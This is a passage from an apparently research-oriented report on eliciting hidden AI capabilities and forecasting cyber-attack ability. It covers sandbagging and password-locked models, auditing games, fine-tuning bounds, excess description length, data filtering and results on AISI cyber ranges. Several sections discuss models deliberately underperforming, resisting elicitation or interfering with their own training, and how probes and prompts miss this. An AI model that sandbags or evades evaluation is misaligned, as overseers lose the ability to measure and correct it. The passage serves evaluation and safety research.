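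Niyigaba and colleagues also trained small adjustments to the chosen heads and compared this method with others on models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the versions built on Mistral's instruction-following model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
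| Prefilled reply | 50.3 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.5 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Trained adjustments to chosen heads | 51.6 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked model, fine-tuning did far worse than a prompt with five examples. This seems to contradict the earlier studies, but the demonstrations used for fine-tuning may explain the result. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from MMLU, while the password lock hides answers to WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from outside the locked subjects helped little, and that multiple-choice tasks needed hundreds of demonstrations. An evaluator who reports that fine-tuning brought out nothing should therefore say how many demonstrations it used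 and where they came from, and show that the same procedure works on a locked model.

### What one demonstration did in the auditing game

In the studies so far, the researchers knew that the models were hiding something, but Taylor and colleagues' auditors did not know whether a given model was. Two of their five models underperformed and three were benign. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then 80 more in which training was allowed. The tests included GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and 78 practice hacking challenges.

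Without training the models, the auditors relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. Both misled them, partly because some prompts improved benign models more than they improved one of the sandbagging models. The auditors ended up confident that only one model was fit to deploy, but that model was sandbagging.

The auditors' probes did somewhat better. The auditors told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its activations on true and false statements, and trained a probe to tell the two roles apart. The probe scores were high across many tasks for the model that the auditors wanted to deploy. They stayed higher than when the model was given the password, even when the researchers compared only questions with the same outcome, right or wrong.

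But harmless quirks of style in a benign model also triggered the probes. Probe scores for the other sandbagging model were no higher when it underperformed than when it had the password. The auditors discovered this by telling the model to underperform and seeing that the score did not rise. They never trusted the probes enough to base their verdicts on them, although Taylor and colleagues consider the probes arguably the best method of that phase.

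The auditors trained the model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a task, then kept the version that scored best. This raised the first sandbagging model above the level it reached when given the password on every task they tried. They ran out of time to train the second model on hacking challenges, the only task it underperformed on. When the researchers later did so, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

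The password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain was not hidden performance. The demonstration may have taught the model something or corrected an ordinary weakness, and choosing the best version by its test score will have inflated the result a little. An auditor who treated the whole gain as sandbagging would overestimate the sandbagging. The larger gain is the relevant one for the forecast about the three engineers, because they can fine-tune too.

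One of the benign models that improved gained 10 points on GPQA, so the auditors wrongly continued to suspect it. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves in the demonstration.

### Fine-tuning as an estimate of what prompts can do

Evaluators of a model that stays on the developer's servers mostly worry about prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the effects of changing a model's weights or activations could predict how well such prompts would work. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning, which here meant further training to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They attacked each version with five methods of finding prompts and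 six methods of altering weights or activations.

In the version that best balanced removing the knowledge with keeping other abilities, accuracy on the biology questions had fallen from 70% to 26%. The best prompts raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Tests with prompts alone would have suggested that the knowledge was almost entirely gone. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps.

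The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompting method on 64 of the 65 models. The AI Security Institute then supplied a prompting attack that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate (one that is rarely too low) of what unfamiliar prompts can achieve.

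The estimate was still too low for 5 of the 65 models, or about 8%. All the models descend from the same original, and most are successive checkpoints from eight unlearning methods, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. The results for refusals were similar but covered only nine models. The biology test was multiple choice, and a model could answer such questions without being able to carry out a long task.

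This estimate applies to attackers who can only write prompts. Once a developer publishes the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model, and the hypothetical engineers could run far more than 16 steps. For them, the score after a short fine-tuning run is closer to a lower bound.

### When fine-tuning bounds a capability

Che and colleagues found a regularity in one family of models. Clymer's essay for Redwood Research gives a more general argument about what a model itself might do in deployment. Fine-tuning bounds the capability if three conditions hold. Any underperformance on the test tasks must also occur on the training tasks, and the training must both penalise it there and succeed in removing it.

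The first condition can fail by chance when there are few tasks to split, as in Clymer's example with ten tasks. Evaluators may also choose different training tasks on purpose, so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure. The auditing game shows the risk of doing this. Training the second sandbagging model on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, but a hacking demonstration did.

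Even on identical tasks, a model might be able to detect that someone else wrote a demonstration. It could then imitate demonstrations well in training and still underperform when it writes its own answers. Evaluators could make authorship harder to detect by mixing human and model text irregularly within each demonstration. They could also check whether the model predicts good answers much better than it produces them, or use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts.

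Training penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations or grades reflect better work than the model is already doing. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with Llama 7B showed that weak demonstrations don't meet this condition. Demonstrations by human experts may not meet it either, if the model is more skilled than the experts or works best in a way that no person would. Clymer notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying human work might make them worse.

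People can partly make up for this by spending more time, for example by taking a week to check or improve what an agent produced in five minutes. Cyber tasks are also easier to grade than most because software can check whether an exploit worked, so an evaluator can reward methods that no human demonstrator would have thought of.

The last condition is that training removes the underperformance it penalises. Clymer expects supervised fine-tuning to do this with few examples, because "stop underperforming" is a simple change, much like dropping refusals. The single-demonstration results support this. But if a model underperforms very rarely, training may penalise it too little to remove the behaviour, which matters if one success among many tasks would be dangerous. Training on short examples may also fail to bring out a skill that the model develops only over a month of work.

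A model might also interfere with its own training to keep underperforming. Clymer argues that this would take very advanced skills, and that developers could disrupt it by adding noise or training only parts of the model. Clymer is more concerned about ordinary failures, such as too few demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to bring out a capability, because a model that never tries a good strategy can't earn a reward for it. The proposed remedy is for people, or a model trained to imitate their advice, to suggest strategies and check that the model being tested carries them out. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning did so, although supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the suppressed capability.

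If developers could show that sandbagging is unlikely, they could skip this argument, and a well-prompted helpful-only model would be enough. Clymer thought that the models of the time could barely reason about such strategies. That assumption is harder to rely on now, because Taylor and colleagues cite later evidence that leading models can behave differently when evaluated and can imitate weaker systems.

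### Whether artificial hiding resembles natural failure

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning works comes from models that researchers built to underperform, and these may be unusually easy to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained most of their models to be good at the task, so the hidden skill was readily accessible. They also locked most of them by fine-tuning, which tends to make superficial changes. In a test with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the number of demonstrations was still small.

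Hiding that is trained into a model could also be harder to detect than hiding that arises naturally. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that worked out its own strategy might do so in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. But such a model might adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities, which a locked model does not do.

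Clymer responds to the worry about resemblance by arguing that if training removes underperformance because this is a simple change to make, how the underperformance arose should not matter much. Developers could support this by testing their method on models that underperform for many reasons. The evidence so far is mixed. Fine-tuning has worked on several kinds of locked model, but Niyigaba and colleagues found that it can fail on an ordinary password-locked one. The success of activation edits depends heavily on how the researchers induced the underperformance.

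Tests on locked models also miss some important failures. They show whether a method can recover a skill that the right prompt would have revealed, but not what a model could do with better tools or after extensive training. Researchers can lock away only skills they already know how to bring out. If the invented model struggles because nobody has found a good way for it to work through an intrusion, a method's success on locked models is little reassurance.

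Tests on locked models can still help estimate w, the probability that a procedure fails on every task even though the capability is present. Suppose the evaluators' fine-tuning procedure succeeds on all ten locked models they try. The 95% upper bound on w is then about 26%. Suppose a cautious forecaster used that bound and started with a 50% probability that the invented model has the capability. That probability could not fall below about 21%, however many tasks the model failed. If all ten models were locked in the same way, the result would justify even less confidence in the procedure. Developers could improve the estimate by adding older models whose evaluations missed a capability that users later found, though Greenblatt and colleagues observe that few such natural cases are known.

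## Measuring the limit of elicitation

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by bringing out a latent skill or by teaching a new one. The forecast about the three engineers counts either as success. But bringing out a latent skill usually takes far less data than teaching a new one, and the engineers can produce only a limited amount.

Suppose an engineer needs a day to write one worked solution. Three engineers could then write about 660 in a year. They could easily supply the solutions if the model needs 10, but if it needs 10,000, the writing would take them about 15 years, unless they found suitable solutions online or had another model write them. A government agency with hundreds of staff could supply either number.

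Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers have an 80% chance of success if the skill is latent and 5% if it is not, while the agency's chances are 90% and 70%. Raising the probability that the skill is latent from 30% to 60% then raises the forecast chance of success from about 28% to 50% for the engineers, but only from 76% to 82% for the agency.

### Counting the bits a model absorbs

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that could help distinguish elicitation from teaching. Excess description length (EDL) measures, in bits, how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data.

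To compute it, researchers record the model's loss on each training label just before they train on it. As in Voita and Titov's method, the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the label, but here the language model does the learning instead of a probe. After training, the researchers measure the average loss on fresh examples from the same source. For n training examples,

EDL = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn) − n × L

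where ℓi is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L is the final average loss on fresh examples. The sum is the length of the message that would transmit all the training labels. The subtracted term is the number of bits the finished model would still need for n new labels. The difference is the information that training has moved from the data into the weights. If training makes several passes over the data, only the first pass counts towards the sum, but later passes can lower L and so raise the EDL.

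Suppose two models both start at a loss of 1 bit per label, the loss from guessing on a yes-or-no question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first gets there after a single example. If it trains on 10 examples, its losses are 1 bit on the first and 0.1 on each of the other nine, or 1.9 bits in total. Subtracting 10 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 0.9 bits. The second model improves linearly over 10,000 examples. Its average loss is 0.55 bits, so its total is about 5,500 bits, and subtracting 10,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of about 4,500 bits. The second model therefore absorbed about 5,000 times as much information to reach the same final loss.

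The next table gives the results for the same two models if training stops after different numbers of examples.

| Training examples | First model, final loss | First model, EDL | Second model, final loss | Second model, EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4,500 |

After 100 examples, the second model has the lower EDL, but only because it has learned almost nothing. A low EDL is therefore a sign of elicitation only if performance has also improved a lot. The trend in EDL per example also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. Between 10 and 10,000 examples, it falls from 0.09 to 0.00009 bits for the first model and rises from 0.0005 to 0.45 bits for the second. Donoway and colleagues likewise expect it to fall steadily in real models during elicitation and to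 rise, at least at first, during teaching.

One example can greatly improve a model's performance. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model asked to add 2 and 2 might reply "4" or "2 × 2", or say that this is a simple addition problem. If it can already add, a single worked example may be enough to show it which kind of reply to give.

The toy case assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source, that both models use the same training procedure, and that researchers score only the labels. It also simplifies by treating improvement as linear. Donoway and colleagues also analyse a task made up of separate concepts, each learned from the first example of it. If 20 concepts appear at random, a model would need about 72 examples on average to see them all. EDL per example would rise until about 36 examples and then fall. A team that first measured at 50 examples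 would see only the fall, and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

### What EDL leaves out

EDL depends on how researchers train the model. Suppose the first model needs 100 examples to improve instead of one, because a lower learning rate makes each update smaller. If it improves linearly, its EDL rises from 0.9 to about 45 bits, even though it started with the same knowledge. Comparisons between models therefore need a common training procedure. The answer format can also add bits, because a model that has to begin every reply with a set phrase will learn the phrase first. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself for this reason.

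A lower loss means that a model predicts better, but it may still be unable to complete a task. Fine-tuning the invented model on transcripts of intrusions could make it much better at predicting the next command without enabling it to break into anything. Averaging can also hide a rare skill. If training lowers the loss by 2 bits only on a kind of flaw that makes up 1% of the test examples, the average falls by just 0.02 bits, yet an attacker might need only that kind of flaw. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning.

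The main drawback of EDL for a forecaster is that it describes training that has already happened. If fine-tuning on 100 examples fails, the EDL will be close to zero, as it would be if the labels were random. The evaluators could not tell from it whether 1,000 examples would have worked.

### How little training can be enough

Researchers can limit how much a model is able to absorb, instead of measuring how much it absorbs. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) did this by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters (weights) and keeping the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a pretrained model's performance and its performance after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered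 held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families.

These numbers are informative because a few parameters can store very little. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, roughly a few sentences of plain text. Such a small change seems unlikely to contain a complex new skill, so most of what produced the better score was probably already in the model. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, since 10,000 parameters can hold 40 kilobytes, the length of a long essay.

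Some of the recovered performance may also come from learning the answer format. A pretrained model often fails to answer in the form the grader expects, and learning that form takes little information. The experiments also depend on knowing the score after full fine-tuning. Nobody knows that score for the invented model, so its evaluators could not tell whether they had recovered half of the gap or a hundredth of it.

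*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance.

This finding would be circular if researchers called a skill latent only because it took few bits to bring out, so they have to control what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments that do this with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion weights and a model called TinyStories-1B. They first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how it learned the target task. The earlier lesson reduced the information required by a factor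 of roughly 10 to 100, and learning the task now looked like elicitation instead of teaching. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, which suggests that it measures learnable structure and not just the amount of training.

These controls are good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference, at least for tasks with short answers that researchers can score label by label. An intrusion is a much longer task, in which the model has to choose actions and revise them when they fail.

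*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* tested longer outputs. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on just 29 written-out chains of reasoning from DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. The larger model's advantage could have come from having more weights to train, so the researchers repeated the training with a LoRA adapter that had 0.03% as many trainable weights. The 32-billion model still improved substantially.

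The study concludes that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. Larger models might instead learn more from each example, and the small adapter does not rule this out. Either way, a small model's failure to benefit from a few examples is weak evidence about what the same examples would do for a larger one. The two smaller models also improved on validation loss, the loss on examples kept out of training. They had evidently learned to predict such traces better without becoming better at reasoning, and EDL cannot detect this gap between prediction and success.

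### Models that never saw the data

To check whether a method can distinguish elicitation from teaching, researchers need models that lack a skill for a known reason. Models trained without the relevant data come closer to this than password-locked models, which have the skill by design.

It matters whether developers withhold knowledge from the start or try to suppress it later. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models with known abilities, such as counting how often one letter appears in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count another letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, say 2, so a model could get all of those examples right by adding 2 to its old count.

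Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added what they call a wrapper, a small transformation on top of it. Removing a few weights or neurons could expose the old ability, and a few steps of training on the original kind of data revived it. If safety training often adds only such a wrapper, that would explain why a little fine-tuning can undo it.

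In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, by filtering their training data. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and others on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on WMDP's biology questions, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

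The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training. For comparison, Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models used at most 16 steps.

Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models saw in training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing time. Their estimate assumes that a suitable data set is readily available, and they note that some actors may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

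The resistance also applied only to knowledge stored in the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved information. If the invented model fails its cyber tasks only because it lacks some facts about the software, the engineers could give it the documentation instead of training it. The amount of fine-tuning that a model withstands can therefore overstate how hard a capability is to obtain.

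Maiwald and colleagues studied data filtering in protein models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a sequence. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions at several sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. BioRiskEval lacked this comparison because its researchers had no unfiltered Evo 2. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data.

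Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and barely affected their predictions of other sequences. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. In the largest model, filtering also lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on viral proteins. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, where the correlation fell by 0.342, compared with 0.018 for the influenza family.

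The tiny drop on influenza has at least two possible explanations. The filtered model may have applied what it learned from other proteins, or the unfiltered model may never have learned much about influenza. Researchers cannot tell which is correct from the list of removed data alone. They have to test the filtered model against the unfiltered one before concluding that the filter removed a skill.

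Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned filtered models on the removed sequences until these models performed as well as unfiltered models of the same size. The figures below show how much computation this took, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). They are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during training.

| Model size (weights) | Cost to recover sequence prediction | Cost to recover mutation prediction |
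|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | below 0.04 | below 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | below 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 processor, which would cost $47 to $79. It is unclear whether filtering will be much more durable in larger models. Recovering sequence prediction cost about 3 to 6 times as much with 3 billion weights as with 650 million. But the larger model needs about 4.6 times as much arithmetic for each token anyway, so it may not have needed more data.

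This retraining was almost certainly teaching, since the researchers trained the models on the data that the filter had removed. It still cost less than $100. If teaching an intrusion skill were equally cheap, the engineers would be limited by the supply of suitable examples rather than by their $50,000 computation budget. Databases already hold large numbers of viral protein sequences, but somebody may have to write the worked solutions to intrusion tasks. A forecaster should therefore estimate the supply of data separately from the cost of computation.

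### Plotting performance against budget

Evaluators can measure how much effort a capability takes without first deciding whether they are eliciting or teaching it. They vary one resource, such as spending on computation, and hold the others fixed, including the time and skill of the people involved. For the invented model, they might set budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000. At each budget, they try the methods they can afford, choose the set-up that performs best on one group of tasks, and score it once on fresh tasks. They then plot these scores against the logarithm of the budget.

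Repeating the runs with different random seeds shows how much of the result is luck. Evaluators can leave extra money unspent, so a dip in the measured curve can only come from chance or a poor choice of set-up.

A second plot can use the number of worked solutions as the budget. The evaluators could draw the same curve for a password-locked model and for a model trained without security data. If the invented model improves after a handful of solutions, as many locked models do, its skill was probably latent. If it needs about as many solutions as the model trained without security data, they are probably teaching it the skill.

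It is tempting to extend such a curve beyond the largest budget tested. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the recovered performance. If evaluators assumed the same shape for money, they could write

S = C × B / (B + H)

where S is the success rate, B is the budget, C is the highest rate the method can reach and H is the budget at which it gets halfway there. Plotted against the logarithm of B, this is a logistic curve. The next table compares a curve with C = 100% and H = $100,000 to one with C = 50% and H = $50,000.

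| Budget | Success rate with a 100% ceiling | Success rate with a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $10,000 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| $50,000 | 33% | 25% |
| $1,000,000 | 91% | 48% |

Evaluators who stopped at $10,000 would need thousands of tasks to tell these curves apart. The difference is minor for the engineers, because both curves predict more than 6 successes in 30 tasks at $50,000, but it is large for an agency with $1 million. The early part of a curve is therefore more useful for forecasting results at a slightly larger budget than for finding the elicitation limit of a much richer actor.

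### Why a plateau bounds only the methods tried

When there are few tasks, the curve may flatten by chance, and the evaluators may wrongly conclude that they have reached the elicitation limit. Suppose the model solves 3 of 30 tasks at $5,000 and 3 of 30 at $10,000. Each result is compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 27%, so the rate could have doubled without the evaluators noticing.

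Even when there are enough tasks to rule out chance, a plateau in performance may reflect a poor elicitation method rather than the limit of the model's ability. For the circuit-broken model's coding task in *The Elicitation Game*, a curve that left out fine-tuning would have stayed low, with no sign that the model had the ability.

The settings within a method also matter. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained random subsets of a model's weights and matched standard methods such as LoRA on various tasks, but only with a larger learning rate than they expected. A team that kept to the usual rate might have seen a plateau and wrongly concluded that training so few weights was not enough. Redwood Research notes that fine-tuning can adjust any part of a model, or even a soft prompt, which is a set of trained numbers that replaces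 written instructions. Each option could produce a different curve.

The trained weights can also run out of capacity. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters do worse than full fine-tuning once the information they must store per trainable weight passes a threshold. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching, though the theoretical reason for these values is unknown. Past the threshold, more examples will barely help, but a larger adapter might. The examples can also be the limit, as when Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weak model.

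Evaluators can look for the cause of a plateau in the curve by changing one thing at a time. They can replace some demonstrations with better ones, enlarge the adapter, try several learning rates and add examples of techniques that the training set lacks. If any of these changes raises the plateau, it was not the model's limit. If none does, and the same procedure succeeds on a positive control, the plateau is a reasonable bound for people who use similar methods and data. The engineers in the forecast may use methods invented after the evaluators drew the curve.

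## Forecasting multi-step cyber skills from their parts

A cyber operation fails if any essential step fails, so its success rate can stay at zero over a wide range of budgets and then rise steeply. An attacker has to recognise a weakness, choose a plan that exploits it, carry out the plan with working commands, and notice and repair mistakes. These are separate skills, and the probe in the invented case concerns only the first.

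Irregular built *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of whole attack scenarios, to address this problem. The firm says models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence, follow a branching plan, or fix errors they caused.

### How small errors compound

Suppose an operation has 32 steps and the model completes each one with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the whole operation with probability p^32. The average number of steps it completes before its first failure is p + p² + … + p^32.

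| Reliability per step | Success on all 32 steps | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 71% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 12% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 0.06% | 23.3 |

Raising per-step reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies the success rate on the whole task by more than five. At 0.90, ten attempts will probably all fail. Ten failures put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 26%, which corresponds to a per-step reliability of 0.96, so they rule out only models more reliable than that.

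The 30 tasks in the invented case are shorter. If each takes ten equally hard steps, the 9.5% bound from the original evaluation corresponds to a reliability of 0.79 per step. The engineers need about 0.85 to solve 6 of the 30 tasks on average. The null result is therefore compatible with a model only six percentage points per step short of the target, but also with a model at 0.50, which would solve about one task in a thousand. Both would probably score zero or close to it, but the better model would complete 3.4 steps on average before failing, compared with 1 for the worse model.

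### Where the formula fails

A model that notices a failed step can often try again. If it completes each step 90% of the time and can retry each failure once with the same chance of success, it gets through each step 99% of the time and all 32 steps 72% of the time. If it recovers from only half of its failures, it gets through each step 95% of the time and all 32 steps 19% of the time. Teaching a model to check its results could therefore greatly improve its end-to-end score without making it better at the individual steps.

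An attacker cannot always retry a failed step. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study, distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep a record of earlier actions. An attacker can analyse a copy of a program as often as necessary, but a login page may lock an account after several wrong guesses, which can prevent every later step from succeeding.

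The formula also fails if the model cannot complete one of the steps. Suppose a model completes 31 of a task's 32 steps with a reliability of 0.99 each but can never complete the other. Its average reliability is 0.96, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 26%, but the true rate is zero. More attempts will not help until somebody finds a way past that step.

Steps may also succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all runs begin with a good plan that gives each step a reliability of 0.98, and the other half begin with a poor plan that gives 0.82. The average reliability is 0.90, which would give a success rate of 3% if steps were independent. The actual rate is about 26%, because nearly all the successes come from the runs with a good plan.

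Evaluators can use the steps where attempts stop to help work out why a model fails. If ten attempts all end at step 16, that step is probably blocking the model. If they end at widely scattered steps, the model is more likely to be unreliable in general, and better error checking or repeated attempts might be enough for it to finish the task.

### The 32-step range

AISI built a practice network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

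AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Both models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

These figures allow a rough check on the compounding formula. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a per-step reliability of about 0.953 and a predicted success rate of 22%. At that rate, it had a 9% chance of failing all ten attempts, as it did. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps corresponds to a reliability of 0.976 and a predicted success rate of 46%, but it succeeded in only 30% of attempts. Both models finished less often than predicted, which could mean that some late steps are harder than the early ones, but ten attempts per model are too few to establish that.

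About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved at another point in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference of at least three successes would occur about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range where the earlier one had got stuck, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

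Counts from ten attempts are imprecise for other models too. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and AISI later reported 3 in 10. The first count is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, and the second with about 7% to 65%.

None of these comparisons measures an elicitation gap, which is how much more one model would achieve with more effort, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are different models and the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview have different weights. The comparison between checkpoints matters more to a developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one, because a null result from the early checkpoint may already be out of date at release.

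The range is also easier than many real networks because it has no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that its success against well-defended ones remains uncertain.

### A network without a planted route

AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had reported that it did best on The Last Ones.

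AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The people who built the range had spent five months on it and knew the models of the time well, yet they badly misjudged how long it would remain unsolved.

So large a difference would have been hard to predict from tests of single skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. Gaps of this size could compound over many steps until one model always succeeds and the other always fails. Alternatively, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been unable to pass one particular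 step on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra also reached the maximum score on the first two skills, so those tests cannot show how far ahead it is.

The result has important limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no person or AI system responded to the attack. An important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, so they skipped part of the intended operation.

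Other features of the test probably lowered the results. AISI notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve performance. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a passage quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That description applies to the models' performance on this network. In Irregular's own tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so the two organisations may define "hardened" differently.

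### More effort on the same model

A forecaster needs studies that keep a model's weights fixed to learn about the elicitation gap. AISI has varied the number of tokens each model may use, and Wei and colleagues have improved a hacking agent within a small computing budget.

| Test | Baseline | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's estimate of the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time | About 2 hours, with 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | About 14 hours |
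| The Last Ones | No model finishes with less than 30 million tokens | Up to 100 million tokens | Mythos Preview finishes 3 of 10 attempts |
| InterCode CTF, a set of beginners' hacking challenges | 58% success in one attempt | 8 hours on one H100 processor | Above 81% |

The Last Ones gives the clearest example of a null result that depended on the token budget. Mythos Preview would have scored zero with a limit of 10 million tokens, and that score would not have shown that the same model could finish the operation with 100 million.

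A fixed token budget cuts off long operations first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew as a power of the time the task takes a skilled person, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would thus need about five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but an evaluator can use the trend to check whether a budget was likely to be enough for the hardest tasks.

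In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues measure whether a model is still improving at the limit by comparing its success rate y at the full budget B with its rate at half of it:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log10 2

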